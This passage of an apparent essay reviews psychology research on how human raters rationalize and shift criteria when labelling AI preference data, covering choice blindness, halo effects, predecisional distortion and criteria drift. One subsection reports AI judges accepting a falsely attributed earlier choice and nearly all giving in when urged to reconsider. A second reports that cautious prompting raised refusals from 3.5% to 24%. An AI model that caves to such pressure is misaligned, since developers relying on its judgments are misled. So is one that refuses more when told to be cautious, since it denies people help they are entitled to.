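Accepting a false choice between faces changes which face people prefer afterwards, and a similar effect in raters would make their labels less reliable. In the 2013 experiment, Johansson and colleagues had 40 participants choose between the same pairs of faces a second time, without swaps. Participants picked the same face as before 93.3% of the time when the first trial had been ordinary, but only 56.6% of the time when it had involved a swap. This comparison includes the swaps people noticed, so it avoids the flaw that Chen and Risen found in older experiments.

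People chose the same face again after 43.8% of the swaps they missed and 82.5% of the swaps they caught. Most second choices after a missed swap therefore went to the face they had originally rejected. This contrast is harder to interpret, because people who barely preferred one face would be more likely both to miss the swap and to choose differently the next time.

Participants had also spent longer looking at the face they were defending, and people often come to like things by seeing more of them. A second experiment tested whether the extra looking mattered. Twenty people went through the swaps, and their consistency fell from 83.3% on ordinary trials to 61.6% after a swap. Another 20 held one of the two photographs for ten seconds, knowing whether it was the one they had chosen. They were 88.3% consistent after holding the chosen face and 78.3% after holding the rejected one. That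 10-point gap could be due to chance. Even if it is real, extra looking would explain less than half of the 22-point drop after swaps.

Johansson and colleagues can't say whether the change came from believing in the false choice or from having to explain it. Grassi and colleagues suspect instead that people knowingly changed their minds and later forgot some of what they had first chosen. This disagreement matters less for preference data than for psychology, because a rater who has knowingly changed their mind will also give a different label next time.

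Something similar can happen in a real labelling job, even though no one swaps the answers. Johansson and colleagues point out that people sometimes choose the option they like less through random variation, and may then come to prefer it because they chose it. A rater might click on the wrong answer, or pick almost at random between two close ones, and then have to write up to 50 words defending the choice.

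But this effect would distort a dataset only if it carried over to new pairs, because raters seldom judge the same pair twice. A rater who had defended one answer for its list of steps, for example, would have to start favouring lists in other pairs. The face experiments can't show whether that happens, because they showed participants the same faces again, and the experiment with AI answers didn't test it.

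### AI judges

The March 2026 experiment also tried the trick on fifteen language models acting as judges, among them Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. After a model chose between two answers, the next message calmly referred to the other answer as its choice. Models accepted the false choice between 0% and 34% of the time, depending on the model. They resisted mainly because they could check their earlier reasoning, which was still in the conversation. Without that text, acceptance could rise from near zero to over 50%. When the message instead urged them to reconsider, nearly all of them gave in. Newer models have since superseded all fifteen, so these rates are weak evidence about the AI judges developers use now.

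## Reweighting criteria in favour of a preferred option

A rater who invents a reason for a preference doesn't change the preference label, but one who shifts the weights on the criteria while still deciding can. The strong version of the reweighting claim is that people revise their idea of what makes an option good until their favourite wins. They do this before they decide and without noticing, even though they see each option's strengths and weaknesses accurately. In the bathroom-mould example, the rater would still admit that answer A has a detail wrong, but would come to feel that clarity matters more for a question like this, and checking the rater's scores against the two answers would reveal no errors.

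The experiments behind this claim involve job applicants, mock trials and consumer products. None used AI answers, so applying their results to raters requires further assumptions.

### Choosing a police chief

Uhlmann and Cohen, in *Constructed Criteria* (2005), asked 73 students to evaluate an applicant for the job of police chief. Each student read about one man or woman who was either well educated with little street experience or streetwise with little education. Students who read about the educated man rated the importance of education at 8.27 on average, compared with 7.07 among those who read about the streetwise man. Education got no such boost when the educated applicant was a woman.

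The students' view of what the job required changed with the applicant's gender, but they did not see the man as tougher or better educated than a woman with the same profile. A halo effect would have raised the man's scores on those traits.

Uhlmann and Cohen's second experiment used a job that people associate with women, professor of women's studies. This time, participants gave more weight to whichever credentials the female applicant had. People therefore seem to favour the gender they think suits the job, and not always men.

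The researchers varied the profiles at random, which avoids the flaw Chen and Risen found in studies that group people by their own choices. The students rated the criteria after reading the profile but before saying whether they would hire the applicant, so they had no stated decision to defend.

The students may already have preferred one applicant, but nobody measured that, and another explanation could account for the same results. Students know little about what police chiefs do. If they picture police chiefs as men, they might infer from an educated man that the job requires education, and infer less from an educated woman. The same reasoning would favour the woman's credentials in women's studies. This reasoning relies on a stereotype and is just as unfair to the rejected applicant, but it doesn't require anyone to want a particular person to win. The sample was also small, with about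 18 students for each of the four profiles.

A rater's job resembles comparing two candidates who are strong in different ways. In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) ran six studies of hiring and college admissions decisions and found that people inflated the value of their preferred candidate's qualifications relative to a competitor's. People did this with both race and gender, whether they favoured their own group or another. Norton and colleagues argue that inflating qualifications this way lets people judge by race or gender while looking unbiased to others and to themselves.

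Suppose one college applicant has better grades and the other has better test scores. An evaluator who says "I went with grades" has given a reasonable justification. The bias appears only when researchers swap the two applicants' grades and test scores, and evaluators then say that test scores matter more. A supervisor who reads one justification at a time would not see it.

Confidence in their own fairness doesn't make people less biased either. In the 2005 experiments, the evaluators who shifted the criteria to favour men believed they were more objective. In 2007, Uhlmann and Cohen reported that making people feel objective led them to rely more on their sexist beliefs.

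### Leanings that develop during a decision

Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996), in *The distortion of information during decisions*, gave participants a prior preference for one option and found that they distorted new information in its favour. Participants who started with no preference, as raters usually do with a new pair of answers, did the same once one option began to lead. In both cases, the distortion was larger than the distortion that follows a decision, which psychologists attribute to cognitive dissonance.

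*Predecisional distortion of product information* reports two similar experiments in which people learned about a pair of hypothetical brands one attribute at a time. They evaluated each new attribute in favour of the brand they currently preferred, even when they didn't have to choose between the brands.

DeKay (2015) reviews this research in *Predecisional Information Distortion* and explains how to measure the effect. Participants evaluate one piece of information, say which option they currently favour, and move on to the next piece. If they are unbiased, their current favourite should not predict how they evaluate the next piece. Researchers can also compare participants' evaluations with those of people who see the same information without having to choose.

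In an experiment with two apartments, both descriptions sometimes included exactly the same feature, such as "tasteful, newly renovated interiors". Participants still judged that the feature favoured whichever apartment they were leaning towards, which is hard to explain unless their preference influenced their judgement. Similarly, a rater might find the same correct formula in two AI answers and count it as a bigger strength in the one they already like.

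Researchers can steer people towards one option by changing which information comes first. This typically moves the share choosing it by 20 to 30 percentage points, although everybody sees the same information in the end. Paying people to be accurate doesn't remove the distortion. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* reports that looking at both sides doesn't remove it either. Before choosing, participants in its three studies searched for information without favouring their preferred option, but they evaluated what they found in its favour. So a rater could fact-check both answers equally and still interpret the results in favour of the one they already prefer.

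In studies of doctors making diagnoses, however, either the order of the information made no difference or the later information counted for more. DeKay suspects that the method produced these results, because the doctors answered several questions about each of the later items, which may have drawn extra attention to them.

### Arguments that fall into line with a verdict

Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, studied shifts across a whole set of considerations by asking 54 students to judge a fictional libel case. An investor had posted a negative message about a software company on an online bulletin board, and the company sued him after it went bankrupt. Each side made six arguments. For example, the company compared the Internet to a newspaper, which is subject to libel law, and the investor compared it to a telephone system,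 which is not.

Before learning about the case, students rated claims similar to its arguments on a scale from -5 to 5. When they later rated the arguments in the context of the case, their opinions had shifted to fit the verdict they were reaching. Students who came to side with the investor tended to agree more with points on that side, whether these concerned the investor's motives or the benefits of free speech.

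The evidence was finely balanced, and the 48 students in the main analysis split 26 to 22 in favour of the company. Yet three quarters of them rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They also misremembered their original opinions as closer to their final ones than they were. If raters do the same, asking them whether their criteria have changed will reveal little.

To test whether opinions shift before a verdict, Holyoak and Simon told 30 of the students to wait for another judge's ruling and had them rate the arguments in the meantime. But these students had to say which side they were leaning towards just before they rated the arguments, which might have encouraged them to make their opinions consistent. The later job-offer experiment by Simon and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about the leaning last. Holyoak and Simon's main analysis also left out six students who changed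 sides between their first leaning and their verdict.

A different experiment is better evidence that changing one judgment can change others. Holyoak and Simon gave participants different information about one consideration in the case. As Simon et al. (2004) summarize it, this changed people's verdicts and their judgments of all the other considerations, including ones with little or no connection to the first. Because the researchers controlled the information, prior opinions can't easily explain the shift.

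*The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* describes further experiments with a complex legal case. People with different attitudes showed similar shifts. When participants changed their minds about the verdict, their evaluations of the facts changed to match.

Holyoak and Simon explain these results with a model called constraint satisfaction. It represents options and considerations as nodes in a network, where compatible nodes strengthen each other and rival nodes inhibit each other. In the mould example, a good opinion of A's clarity would increase support for A. Because the links run both ways, that support would then raise the rater's opinion of A's other strengths and lower their opinion of B's. The process repeats until the network settles, usually with one option clearly ahead. An initial advantage for A can therefore grow even if the rater doesn't want A to win.

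These shifts might also carry over from one judgment to the next. Holyoak and Simon found that a first legal case influenced students' decisions in a second one that raised different legal issues. This is closer to a rater's situation than choosing between the same two faces again. It would matter for training data if a rater who came to value clarity while favouring one answer kept valuing it for other prompts. However, legal cases can share underlying questions, such as how free speech should be, while prompts about mould and renewable energy do not.

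### The hiring result fails to replicate

Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020) repeated the police chief experiment in *Creative destruction in science*, with a larger sample and an analysis plan fixed in advance. Uhlmann was one of the researchers, so it is harder to blame the outcome on a hostile or careless replication.

The original result did not replicate. Male evaluators slightly favoured the woman, by 0.13 standard deviations, and female evaluators showed almost no preference. The candidate's gender had no overall effect on the hiring criteria. It did have an effect among evaluators who considered themselves highly objective, but their criteria favoured women, the opposite of the 2005 result. Of 194 scientists who forecast the results, 184 expected male evaluators to discriminate against the woman.

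Tierney and colleagues find the most support for the explanation that many participants now recognize this kind of experiment and don't want to look sexist. Participants who had taken part in a similar study before were more likely to favour the woman, as were those who strongly rejected sexist beliefs. Another possible explanation is that attitudes to women in such jobs changed over the 15 years. In partial support of the original theory, men became less favourable to the woman after the researchers threatened their self-image, though even then they did not prefer the man.

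The ratings of 8.27 and 7.07 are therefore weak evidence now. But the replication is a weak test of the general idea that people adjust their criteria to suit a favourite, because most evaluators hardly had one. A preference of 0.13 standard deviations would probably shift criteria only slightly. The result for evaluators who described themselves as objective fits the idea if their favourite had changed, but it comes from one subgroup in a study that tested many effects. Norton and colleagues' studies date from the same period as the original and also involve race and gender, so they may be doubtful for the same reasons.

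### Wanting an answer to win and expecting it to

Psychologists call the tendency to reach the conclusions one wants to reach "motivated reasoning". *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes Ziva Kunda's 1990 account, which distinguishes accuracy goals, where people try to get the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. Someone can have both at once, and "motivated reasoning" usually refers to cases where the directional goal dominates.

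People can also change their criteria to fit what they already believe, even when they don't want it to be true. Suppose two AI answers discuss whether coffee harms the heart. One relies on a randomized trial that found no harm, the other on a long-running survey that found some. A rater who loves coffee may decide that only randomized trials count, while a rater who has always heard that coffee is harmful may decide that the trial was too short to be good evidence, even if they wish it were right.

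The second rater may be reasonable, because it makes sense to look harder for a flaw in a new finding when it contradicts something we have good grounds to believe. But the rater's standard is inconsistent if they would have called the same trial decisive had it found harm.

People's hopes and beliefs usually agree, so it is hard to tell which of the two shapes their criteria for good evidence. In 2011, Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross studied people whose hopes and beliefs conflicted. These people believed that home care was better for children but planned to put their own future children in day care. Participants read about studies comparing the two types of care, some of which had assigned children at random, while others had compared statistically matched children. Despite believing that home care was better, the conflicted group preferred whichever method had produced the result they hoped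 for, that day care does no harm.

Tierney and colleagues tested this again with data from a much larger sample, which Charles Ebersole had collected, and found the reverse. People's beliefs predicted how they judged the methods, and their hopes did not. Ebersole had also included actual parents, who should have had more reason to defend the care they had chosen, but they showed no more bias than people who were only planning to have children. (The bias towards prior beliefs disappeared among participants who had committed to a method before seeing the results.)

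This was a new analysis of existing data, and Tierney and colleagues admit that beliefs and desires are hard to measure accurately. Still, it is evidence against the assumption that people change their criteria mainly because they want something. Raters could rationalize even if that assumption is wrong, since their initial leaning could come from a hope, an expectation or a good opening line. However, the cause affects what a developer should do. Removing a rater's stake in the outcome might reduce wishful thinking, but it would not help a rater who is already trying to be accurate and expects one answer to be better.

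### Whether raters lean early

For any of this to affect preference labels, raters must lean towards an answer before they finish judging it. The brand experiments suggest that people readily form such leanings, even about products that don't exist. Like the participants in those experiments, raters get their information in sequence, because they read one sentence after another. The evidence from AI preference data is weaker. Lambert lists a bias towards the beginning of an answer, but either an early leaning or skimming the rest would produce it.

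The experiments also differ from a rater's work in ways that could matter. Participants in the brand studies saw one attribute at a time, and the researchers had chosen fairly ambiguous information. A rater sees two complete answers and can go back and forth between them. However, Holyoak and Simon's students could also look back at the whole case, and their opinions still shifted, so having all the information available is probably no guarantee against such shifts.

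Experience might offer more protection. According to DeKay, one experiment eliminated distortion by having people consider detailed descriptions of the options' attributes before they began to choose. Raters who apply the same criteria all day may likewise have already decided how good a clear explanation is and how bad a minor error is, or they may instead have formed a habit of preferring certain kinds of answers.

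### Whether the criteria leave room

Even a rater with a strong leaning can't always rescue the answer they like by changing the weights. Suppose only accuracy and clarity count, with weights of w and 1 - w. If A trails B by d points on accuracy but leads by e points on clarity, A wins when

w < e/(d + e)

For the mould answers, this gives the tipping point of 0.6, not far below the rater's original 0.7. If A led by only 1 point on clarity, the tipping point would be one third, and the rater would have to cut the weight on accuracy by more than half. If A were worse on both criteria, no weights could make it win. Reweighting can therefore change labels only when each answer is better on some criterion, and most easily when the totals are close.

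Many raters have a lot of freedom in such cases, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both left much to their raters' judgment. The HelpSteer2 guidelines fix the order of priorities, but a rater still has to decide which criterion a fault falls under. A rater who likes answer A could treat its wrong detail as loose wording, and so count it against A's clarity rather than its correctness.

We lack evidence that raters use this freedom to help the answer they favour. Their frequent disagreements don't show it, because two raters with different but stable criteria would also disagree.

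### What a paid rater could want

The remaining assumption is that raters have some motive to shift their criteria towards the answer they favour. Participants in the childcare study could have cared a great deal about whether day care harms children, but a person paid to compare two answers about mould has no such interest in which one wins. Kunda's definition is broad enough to include mundane goals, such as earning money or saving effort. Hutmacher and colleagues consider it an open question whether such goals are enough to bias people's reasoning, or whether this happens only when a conclusion touches on their identity.

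Political prompts are the most obvious place to look, because a rater may want to see their own side endorsed. In *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization*, Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2019) tested 3,001 paid workers on the website Mechanical Turk, a group much like the people who rate AI responses. Each worker took a position on one of five issues, such as fracking or the gold standard, and then rated from 1 to 9 how compelling they found various reasons.

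Among the 1,000 who saw reasons for both sides, 915 kept their position. They rated the reasons for their own side about 1.8 points higher on average than the reasons against it. The gap was still about 1.4 points among the 234 who said that no reasons had influenced their initial choice. The ratings measured how compelling each reason was, which is close to giving it a weight, so the gap looks like the pattern that critics of preference data fear.

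Stanley and colleagues interpret the gap as motivated bias. But they didn't assign the positions at random, and people's values could explain both their positions and their ratings. Someone who cares deeply about animals may oppose animal testing on instinct and then sincerely find the arguments against it more compelling, without changing any criteria.

On everyday prompts, a rater may want to look consistent. If they have already given response A a higher helpfulness score, choosing B could look careless, so they have a reason to make later answers fit earlier ones. But the same wish could also keep their criteria stable, because a rater who has just written that accuracy decided one pair may hesitate to say that clarity decided the next.

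Wanting to finish quickly is an even less certain cause. Lee and Holyoak found that choices were faster when people's ratings of the two options had moved further apart, so a shift in criteria might help a rater settle a difficult pair. But a rater in a hurry could more easily stop reading, and would then miss A's mistake and score A too high for accuracy without changing the weights.

Quality checks could give raters a stake in a particular answer. If an employer compares each rater's verdicts with other raters' verdicts, the safest choice is the answer that most people will probably prefer. A rater who expects others to like long, well-formatted answers has a reason to favour them and to decide that thoroughness matters. The participants in the hiring replication who seemed to guess what the researchers were looking for may have done something similar. But a rater can also pick the expected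 winner, and so give a wrong label, without privately changing their criteria.

Raters may not need a motive to change their criteria. People who have judged thousands of AI answers will have beliefs about what good ones look like, and the childcare data suggest that beliefs can affect standards even when hopes do not. The brand and legal experiments suggest that even a slight early lead is enough to shift standards. This is the most plausible version of the argument for raters, since it doesn't depend on their caring which answer wins.

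It also has the weakest evidence that the weights themselves change. Most experiments on early leanings measured how people evaluated particular pieces of information, which corresponds to a rater's scores. Simon and colleagues asked about importance separately. In the version of their job-offer experiment with no attractive location to tip the choice, importance ratings diverged reliably for only one of four features, the commute. The result for the office narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), and ratings for salary and vacation showed no reliable change.

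## Overall impressions that colour the separate scores

In the bathroom-mould example, a rater who leans towards answer A can make it win by raising its accuracy score without changing the weights. The rater would still appear to have followed the rubric exactly.

If the rater gave A the higher score because they liked it overall, this is the halo effect, which Edward Thorndike named in 1920. In its weak form, people use an overall impression to fill in what they don't know or to interpret something ambiguous. A rater who hasn't checked A's doubtful detail might assume it is correct because the answer is well written. In the strong form, the impression changes how people judge things they can see for themselves, so a rater who likes A finds even its muddled sentences clear.

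### The warm and the cold lecturer

*The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the classic demonstration of the strong form. In the study, 118 students watched a seven-minute interview with a psychology instructor, a Belgian with a marked French accent. Half saw him act warmly, saying for example that class discussion stimulated him. The other half saw him act coldly and explain that he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. On an eight-point scale, the students' liking for him averaged 5.48 in the warm version and 3.18 in the cold one.

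The students also rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the warm group liked his accent, and a large majority of the cold group found it irritating.

The instructor may have smiled more when acting warmly. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed the interviews without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both versions. Silent video couldn't test his accent, so the accent result depends on his accent being the same in both.

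When the researchers asked some of the students whether their liking for him had influenced the other ratings, most said it hadn't. One protested, "Before he even began talking, I made my judgment about his appearance". Students who saw the cold version and answered the reverse question said that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, roughly the opposite of what had happened. A rater who says that poor clarity lowered their opinion of an answer could be sincerely mistaken in the same way.

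Other experiments found similar effects. Nisbett and Wilson describe one in which male college students gave an essay higher marks when they believed an attractive woman had written it, especially if the essay was poor. *She just doesn't look like a philosopher* (Forgas, 2011) describes another in which students judged a guest lecturer to be taller when someone introduced him as a high-status academic. All these impressions were of people, though. Two competent answers about mould will rarely differ in charm as much as the two versions of the Belgian instructor did.

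### Correlated scores in AI data

Some preference datasets include several scores for each answer, so researchers can check how closely the scores are related. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 datasets, raters scored helpfulness, which is close to an overall verdict, and four narrower qualities. *HelpSteer* (2023) and *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) report how strongly each quality correlated with helpfulness, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

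| Quality | First HelpSteer dataset | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Both papers treat these figures as evidence of what makes an answer seem helpful. Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness came to matter more in HelpSteer2 because nearly all the newer answers were coherent, with an average coherence score of 3.64 out of 4. But a halo effect, in which raters score an answer as more correct because they find it helpful, would also produce a high correlation.

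Careful raters would also produce correlated scores if the better answers were better in several ways. The HelpSteer2 answers came from human writers and from models of very different sizes, and stronger models tend to be both more accurate and more useful. Helpfulness also partly depends on correctness, since wrong advice about bleach, for example, isn't helpful.

Nisbett and Wilson point out that two ratings can also go together without either judgment influencing the other. A football player might like hearty men and find brawn handsome, while a drama student might like witty men and prefer a lean look. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men tend to be lean, both students will rate the men they like as better looking.

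The low correlations in the table don't rule out a halo effect either. An answer can be too long or too short, so a rater who likes it has no reason to move its verbosity score up rather than down. The same rater does have a reason to raise its coherence score, but most answers scored near the top for coherence, which left little room for a correlation to show.

Helpfulness and correctness scores in HelpSteer2 correlate at 0.94, and a rough calculation suggests that the quality of the answers doesn't fully explain this. After filtering, agreement between raters was 0.79 for both scores. If the errors in the two scores were unrelated, scores this noisy should correlate at no more than about 0.79, or about 0.92 after averaging three raters. Raters who scored an answer higher than others did for correctness therefore probably did the same for helpfulness. This could be a halo effect, but a rater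 who overlooks a false claim will also score both too high.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applies the same idea more rigorously to essay scoring. It removes the part of each score that essay quality and judge severity can explain, then measures how much the remaining parts correlate. Trained human raters and language models both showed some remaining correlation. A check using the same essays and scoring scales found no credible difference between the models and people, although an initial comparison had suggested that the models showed at least as much correlation.

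Asking a language model to score each quality of the essays in a separate request roughly halved the leftover correlation. This is better evidence of a halo effect than any correlation alone, because only the way of asking changed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise had AI judges consider one criterion at a time, partly to avoid halo effects.

AI-scored preference data could have the same problem. *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (2025) explains that in the UltraFeedback dataset, GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. *UltraFeedback* (2023) describes a reward model trained on the average of these scores. Averaging reduces independent errors, but it doesn't remove the effect of an overall impression that shifts all four scores in the same direction.

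### Changing the tone but not the facts

To show a halo effect in ratings of AI answers, researchers could randomly give each rater a friendly or a plain version of the mould answer. Both versions would have the same steps and wrong detail. If the friendly version averaged 7 for accuracy and the plain one 6, the tone must have made the difference. The researchers would also need a control like the silent interviews, such as a fact-checker confirming that both versions make the same claims.

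Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo came close to this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They gave language models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use complex or simple language. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the 1,500 resulting answers, a second gave overall scores, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. Because the instructions could change how many errors the answers really contained, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

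The crowdworkers missed some factual errors in every kind of answer, but they missed more in the assertive ones. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, but the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they had fewer claims to get wrong.

Hosking and colleagues didn't hold the facts constant across answers, so their findings depend on their own checks, which they admit were not strictly unbiased. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. They left refusals out of their main analysis, but say that including them doesn't significantly change the conclusions.

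It is less clear whether this is a halo effect. The crowdworkers who marked errors didn't give overall scores, so they may have trusted confident claims without liking the answer more. A halo effect might also have improved judgments of relevance, formatting and self-contradiction, but assertiveness made no significant difference to these. Overall quality scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues note that better answers may simply sound more assertive. The factual scores are unreliable for a developer whether or not a halo effect is the cause.

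Another test in the same paper examines overall impressions more directly. The researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different prompt. Such an answer deserves a low score for relevance, but the mismatch doesn't make its facts less true, and the instructions said to judge factual errors regardless of the request. Crowdworkers still marked more factual errors and contradictions in these answers. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people decide early that an answer is bad and then expect it to contain errors. Some crowdworkers may instead have ignored the instructions and counted a wrong answer to the question as a factual error.

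The raters marked the mismatched answers down on some criteria, but marks for repetition and refusal stayed about the same. Refusals are easy to spot, while checking facts takes work, and agreement between crowdworkers was 0.94 for refusals and only 0.64 for factual errors. This fits the weak form of the halo effect, in which raters rely on an overall impression for qualities they haven't checked. Accuracy would then be among the scores most at risk, although it is often the one developers care about most.

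### Essay markers thinking aloud

These experiments don't show how an individual rater gets from an impression to a set of scores. Education researchers have studied this by asking essay markers to think aloud as they work. Marking essays is similar to rating AI answers, since both involve reading a text, judging it against written criteria, and entering scores.

In *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, Lumley (2002) recorded four experienced raters as each marked 24 texts from an English test for people seeking to settle in Australia. The raters gave scores from 0 to 5 in four categories, such as grammar and organization. They read each text and formed an overall impression before working through the categories. About 89% of the 3,747 comments they made while scoring referred to features named in the scale, so they appeared to follow it closely.

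One rater struggled to score a text that was good but very short. The scale didn't mention length, and its wording pointed to a 4 for the first category, but the rater felt that the text didn't deserve a score that high. The rater considered a 3 for organization but couldn't find a reason for it. After provisionally giving a 4 for presentation, the rater remarked, "I feel like I have to kind of modify something", and then lowered that score to 3 because of a couple of spelling mistakes. The final scores were 4, 3, 4 and 3. Someone reading them would conclude that the writer had a problem with presentation, when the rater's real complaint was that the text was too short.

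Lumley concludes that raters used the wording of the scale mainly to justify their scores. However, to bring out the difficulties of rating, Lumley chose texts that had received surprising scores in the original test. The study therefore can't show how often raters adjust scores on ordinary texts.

In *Mark my words*, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) recorded 12 lecturers at two English universities as each graded two student assignments. None scored each criterion separately and then combined the scores. Almost all seemed to reach an overall judgment first. Four had no written criteria to hand, and two more had them but didn't use them to decide the grade. Lecturers who did consult the criteria mostly used them to refine, check or defend a grade they already had in mind.

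Checking a first impression against the criteria can still help. One lecturer who had thought an essay was upper second class began to wonder whether it was a first, and turned to the written standards for help. Bloxham and colleagues suggest that checking an impression in this way may be the only practical use of criteria in such complex judgments, and they don't think the lecturers were being cynical. The lecturers were volunteers, and thinking aloud for a researcher may have changed how they worked.

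Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, describes university teachers who change the scores for individual criteria until the total gives the grade they think is right. Many of these teachers were reluctant to tell students or colleagues about it because it could look like fudging. The evidence comes from conversations with academics, not a counted sample, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

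But Sadler defends the overall judgment. A list of criteria covers only some of what can make a piece of work good, and a brilliant essay may not excel on every item. If the teacher is right about the essay, the grade is sound and only the scores for the criteria are false. The same could be true of a rater who correctly prefers the answer with the bleach warning but has no safety criterion, so gives it extra points for clarity.

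HelpSteer2 raters have less reason than Sadler's teachers to adjust separate scores to fit an overall impression, because no formula adds the raters' scores into a total. They may still want their scores to look consistent with their preference.

### Reading attribute scores as a developer

If raters prefer answer A and score it higher for accuracy, a developer can conclude that they considered A more accurate, but not that they preferred it for its accuracy or that it really is more accurate.

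The PRISM dataset shows how hard it is to learn why people prefer a response by asking them directly. Participants talked with several AI models and rated their responses. After each conversation, they scored their top-rated response on seven attributes, such as factuality and fluency, and said how much each attribute had mattered in choosing it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 participants and found that the importance they gave each attribute followed their own scores for it more closely than features measured from the text. That would happen if people chose responses for the qualities they saw in them, but it would also happen if liking a response raised both the scores and the stated importance.

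Scores also can't show the influence of something the form leaves out. The PRISM survey didn't ask about length, formatting or refusal language, but Chen and colleagues found that these were at least as strongly associated with ratings as text measures designed to match the attributes it did ask about. Those measures are approximations, so they may understate how much the attributes mattered.

Separate scores are more informative when one of them conflicts with the rater's overall preference. If a rater prefers answer A but scores B higher for accuracy, the overall impression can't have fully determined the accuracy score, and the developer can look for what outweighed accuracy. If every score favours the preferred answer, that answer may be better in every way, or every score may reflect the same good impression.

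Adding raters partly averages out individual preferences, such as one person's liking for a friendly opening, but it doesn't remove a bias that nearly everyone shares, such as being impressed by a confident tone. To find out whether accuracy scores reflect how accurate the answers are, a developer has to check a sample of answers independently, as Hosking and colleagues did, and see whether raters miss more errors in some styles than in others.

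## Criteria that raters learn by reading answers

Some raters change their criteria because they learn something from the answers, as when a rater reads the bleach warning and realizes that safety should count. Few people can list everything that matters in an answer before reading any, so the revised criteria may just be better informed.

Researchers noticed this well before people rated chatbots. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) used the term "concept evolution" for changes in a labeler's idea of a category, such as spam email. They warned that these changes can make labels inconsistent, and they designed tools to help people refine the category as they work rather than to prevent the changes. People labeled more consistently with these tools than with the traditional method.

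### Nine developers grade a model's outputs

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed something similar when people graded a language model's outputs. They built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks. The developer chooses criteria, many of them suggested by GPT-4, and grades a sample of outputs thumbs up or thumbs down. The tool writes several versions of a check for each criterion and keeps the one that best matches the developer's grades.

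All nine participants had built products with language models. They evaluated a prompt that had GPT-3.5-Turbo pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets and describe each one in a sentence. The prompt required every entity to appear in a knowledge base like Wikipedia and excluded hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud. Some stopped after grading ten answers, while others graded for as long as ten minutes.

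Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two of them required entities to be proper nouns and at first gave a thumbs down to any output with an exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

A sixth participant noticed that some outputs kept the hashtags from the tweets while others dropped the symbol, listing "Nike" instead of "#Nike". The participant hadn't considered whether dropping it was acceptable, and remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it". Of two others, one didn't want Nike in the output at all, and the other wanted the name without the symbol. Here people learned from the outputs that their rule was ambiguous, rather than finding a reason to bend it.

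Shankar and colleagues call these changes "criteria drift". They say people need criteria to grade outputs but find out what their criteria are by grading. One participant who graded before choosing any criteria discovered rules that weren't in the prompt. Another, who had chosen criteria first, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing theirs. Even those who graded first kept refining their criteria.

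One of the two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule twice gave an output a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad. Shankar and colleagues comment that this may be good labelling practice but misleads a tool meant to learn what the person wants. Consistent labels therefore don't prove that a rater still believes in the criteria behind them.

### Whether criteria can ever settle

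Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't completely determine their criteria before judging outputs. They also doubt that more time would have helped, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw. A new model or a changed prompt could produce new kinds of failure and lead people to revise their criteria again. They compare this to courts, which never fully settle their standards because new cases keep arriving, and to teachers who update a marking rubric when they see which mistakes are common.

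The study suggests that a list of criteria written in advance will probably be incomplete, but it may still cover most of what matters. Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised that the criteria GPT-4 had suggested from the prompt reflected what they wanted, though they still removed some and usually added one or two of their own.

The study was also small and qualitative, and Shankar and colleagues designed it to learn how developers might use their tool. They didn't measure whether the changed criteria led to better grades. Participants had little time to revise their criteria repeatedly, and the tool made them start a new round whenever they wanted to add a criterion. A longer study might have found that the criteria drifted more or that they eventually settled.

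The developers were free to decide what a good output was, while a paid preference rater usually works for someone else and may have instructions to follow. A change in criteria that is reasonable for a developer could depart from a rater's rubric. The developers also graded outputs one at a time, so the study can't show whether people change their criteria to favor one answer over another.

### Criteria written before and after seeing answers

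Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, separated the two stages more clearly. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten lay people who had received help with nutrition or mathematics. Each participant read three prompts from one of the two fields, such as a request for weight-loss advice. Participants spent about 10 minutes per prompt writing criteria before seeing any answers, then about 15 minutes reading three AI answers and refining or adding to their criteria. Five language models went through the same two stages.

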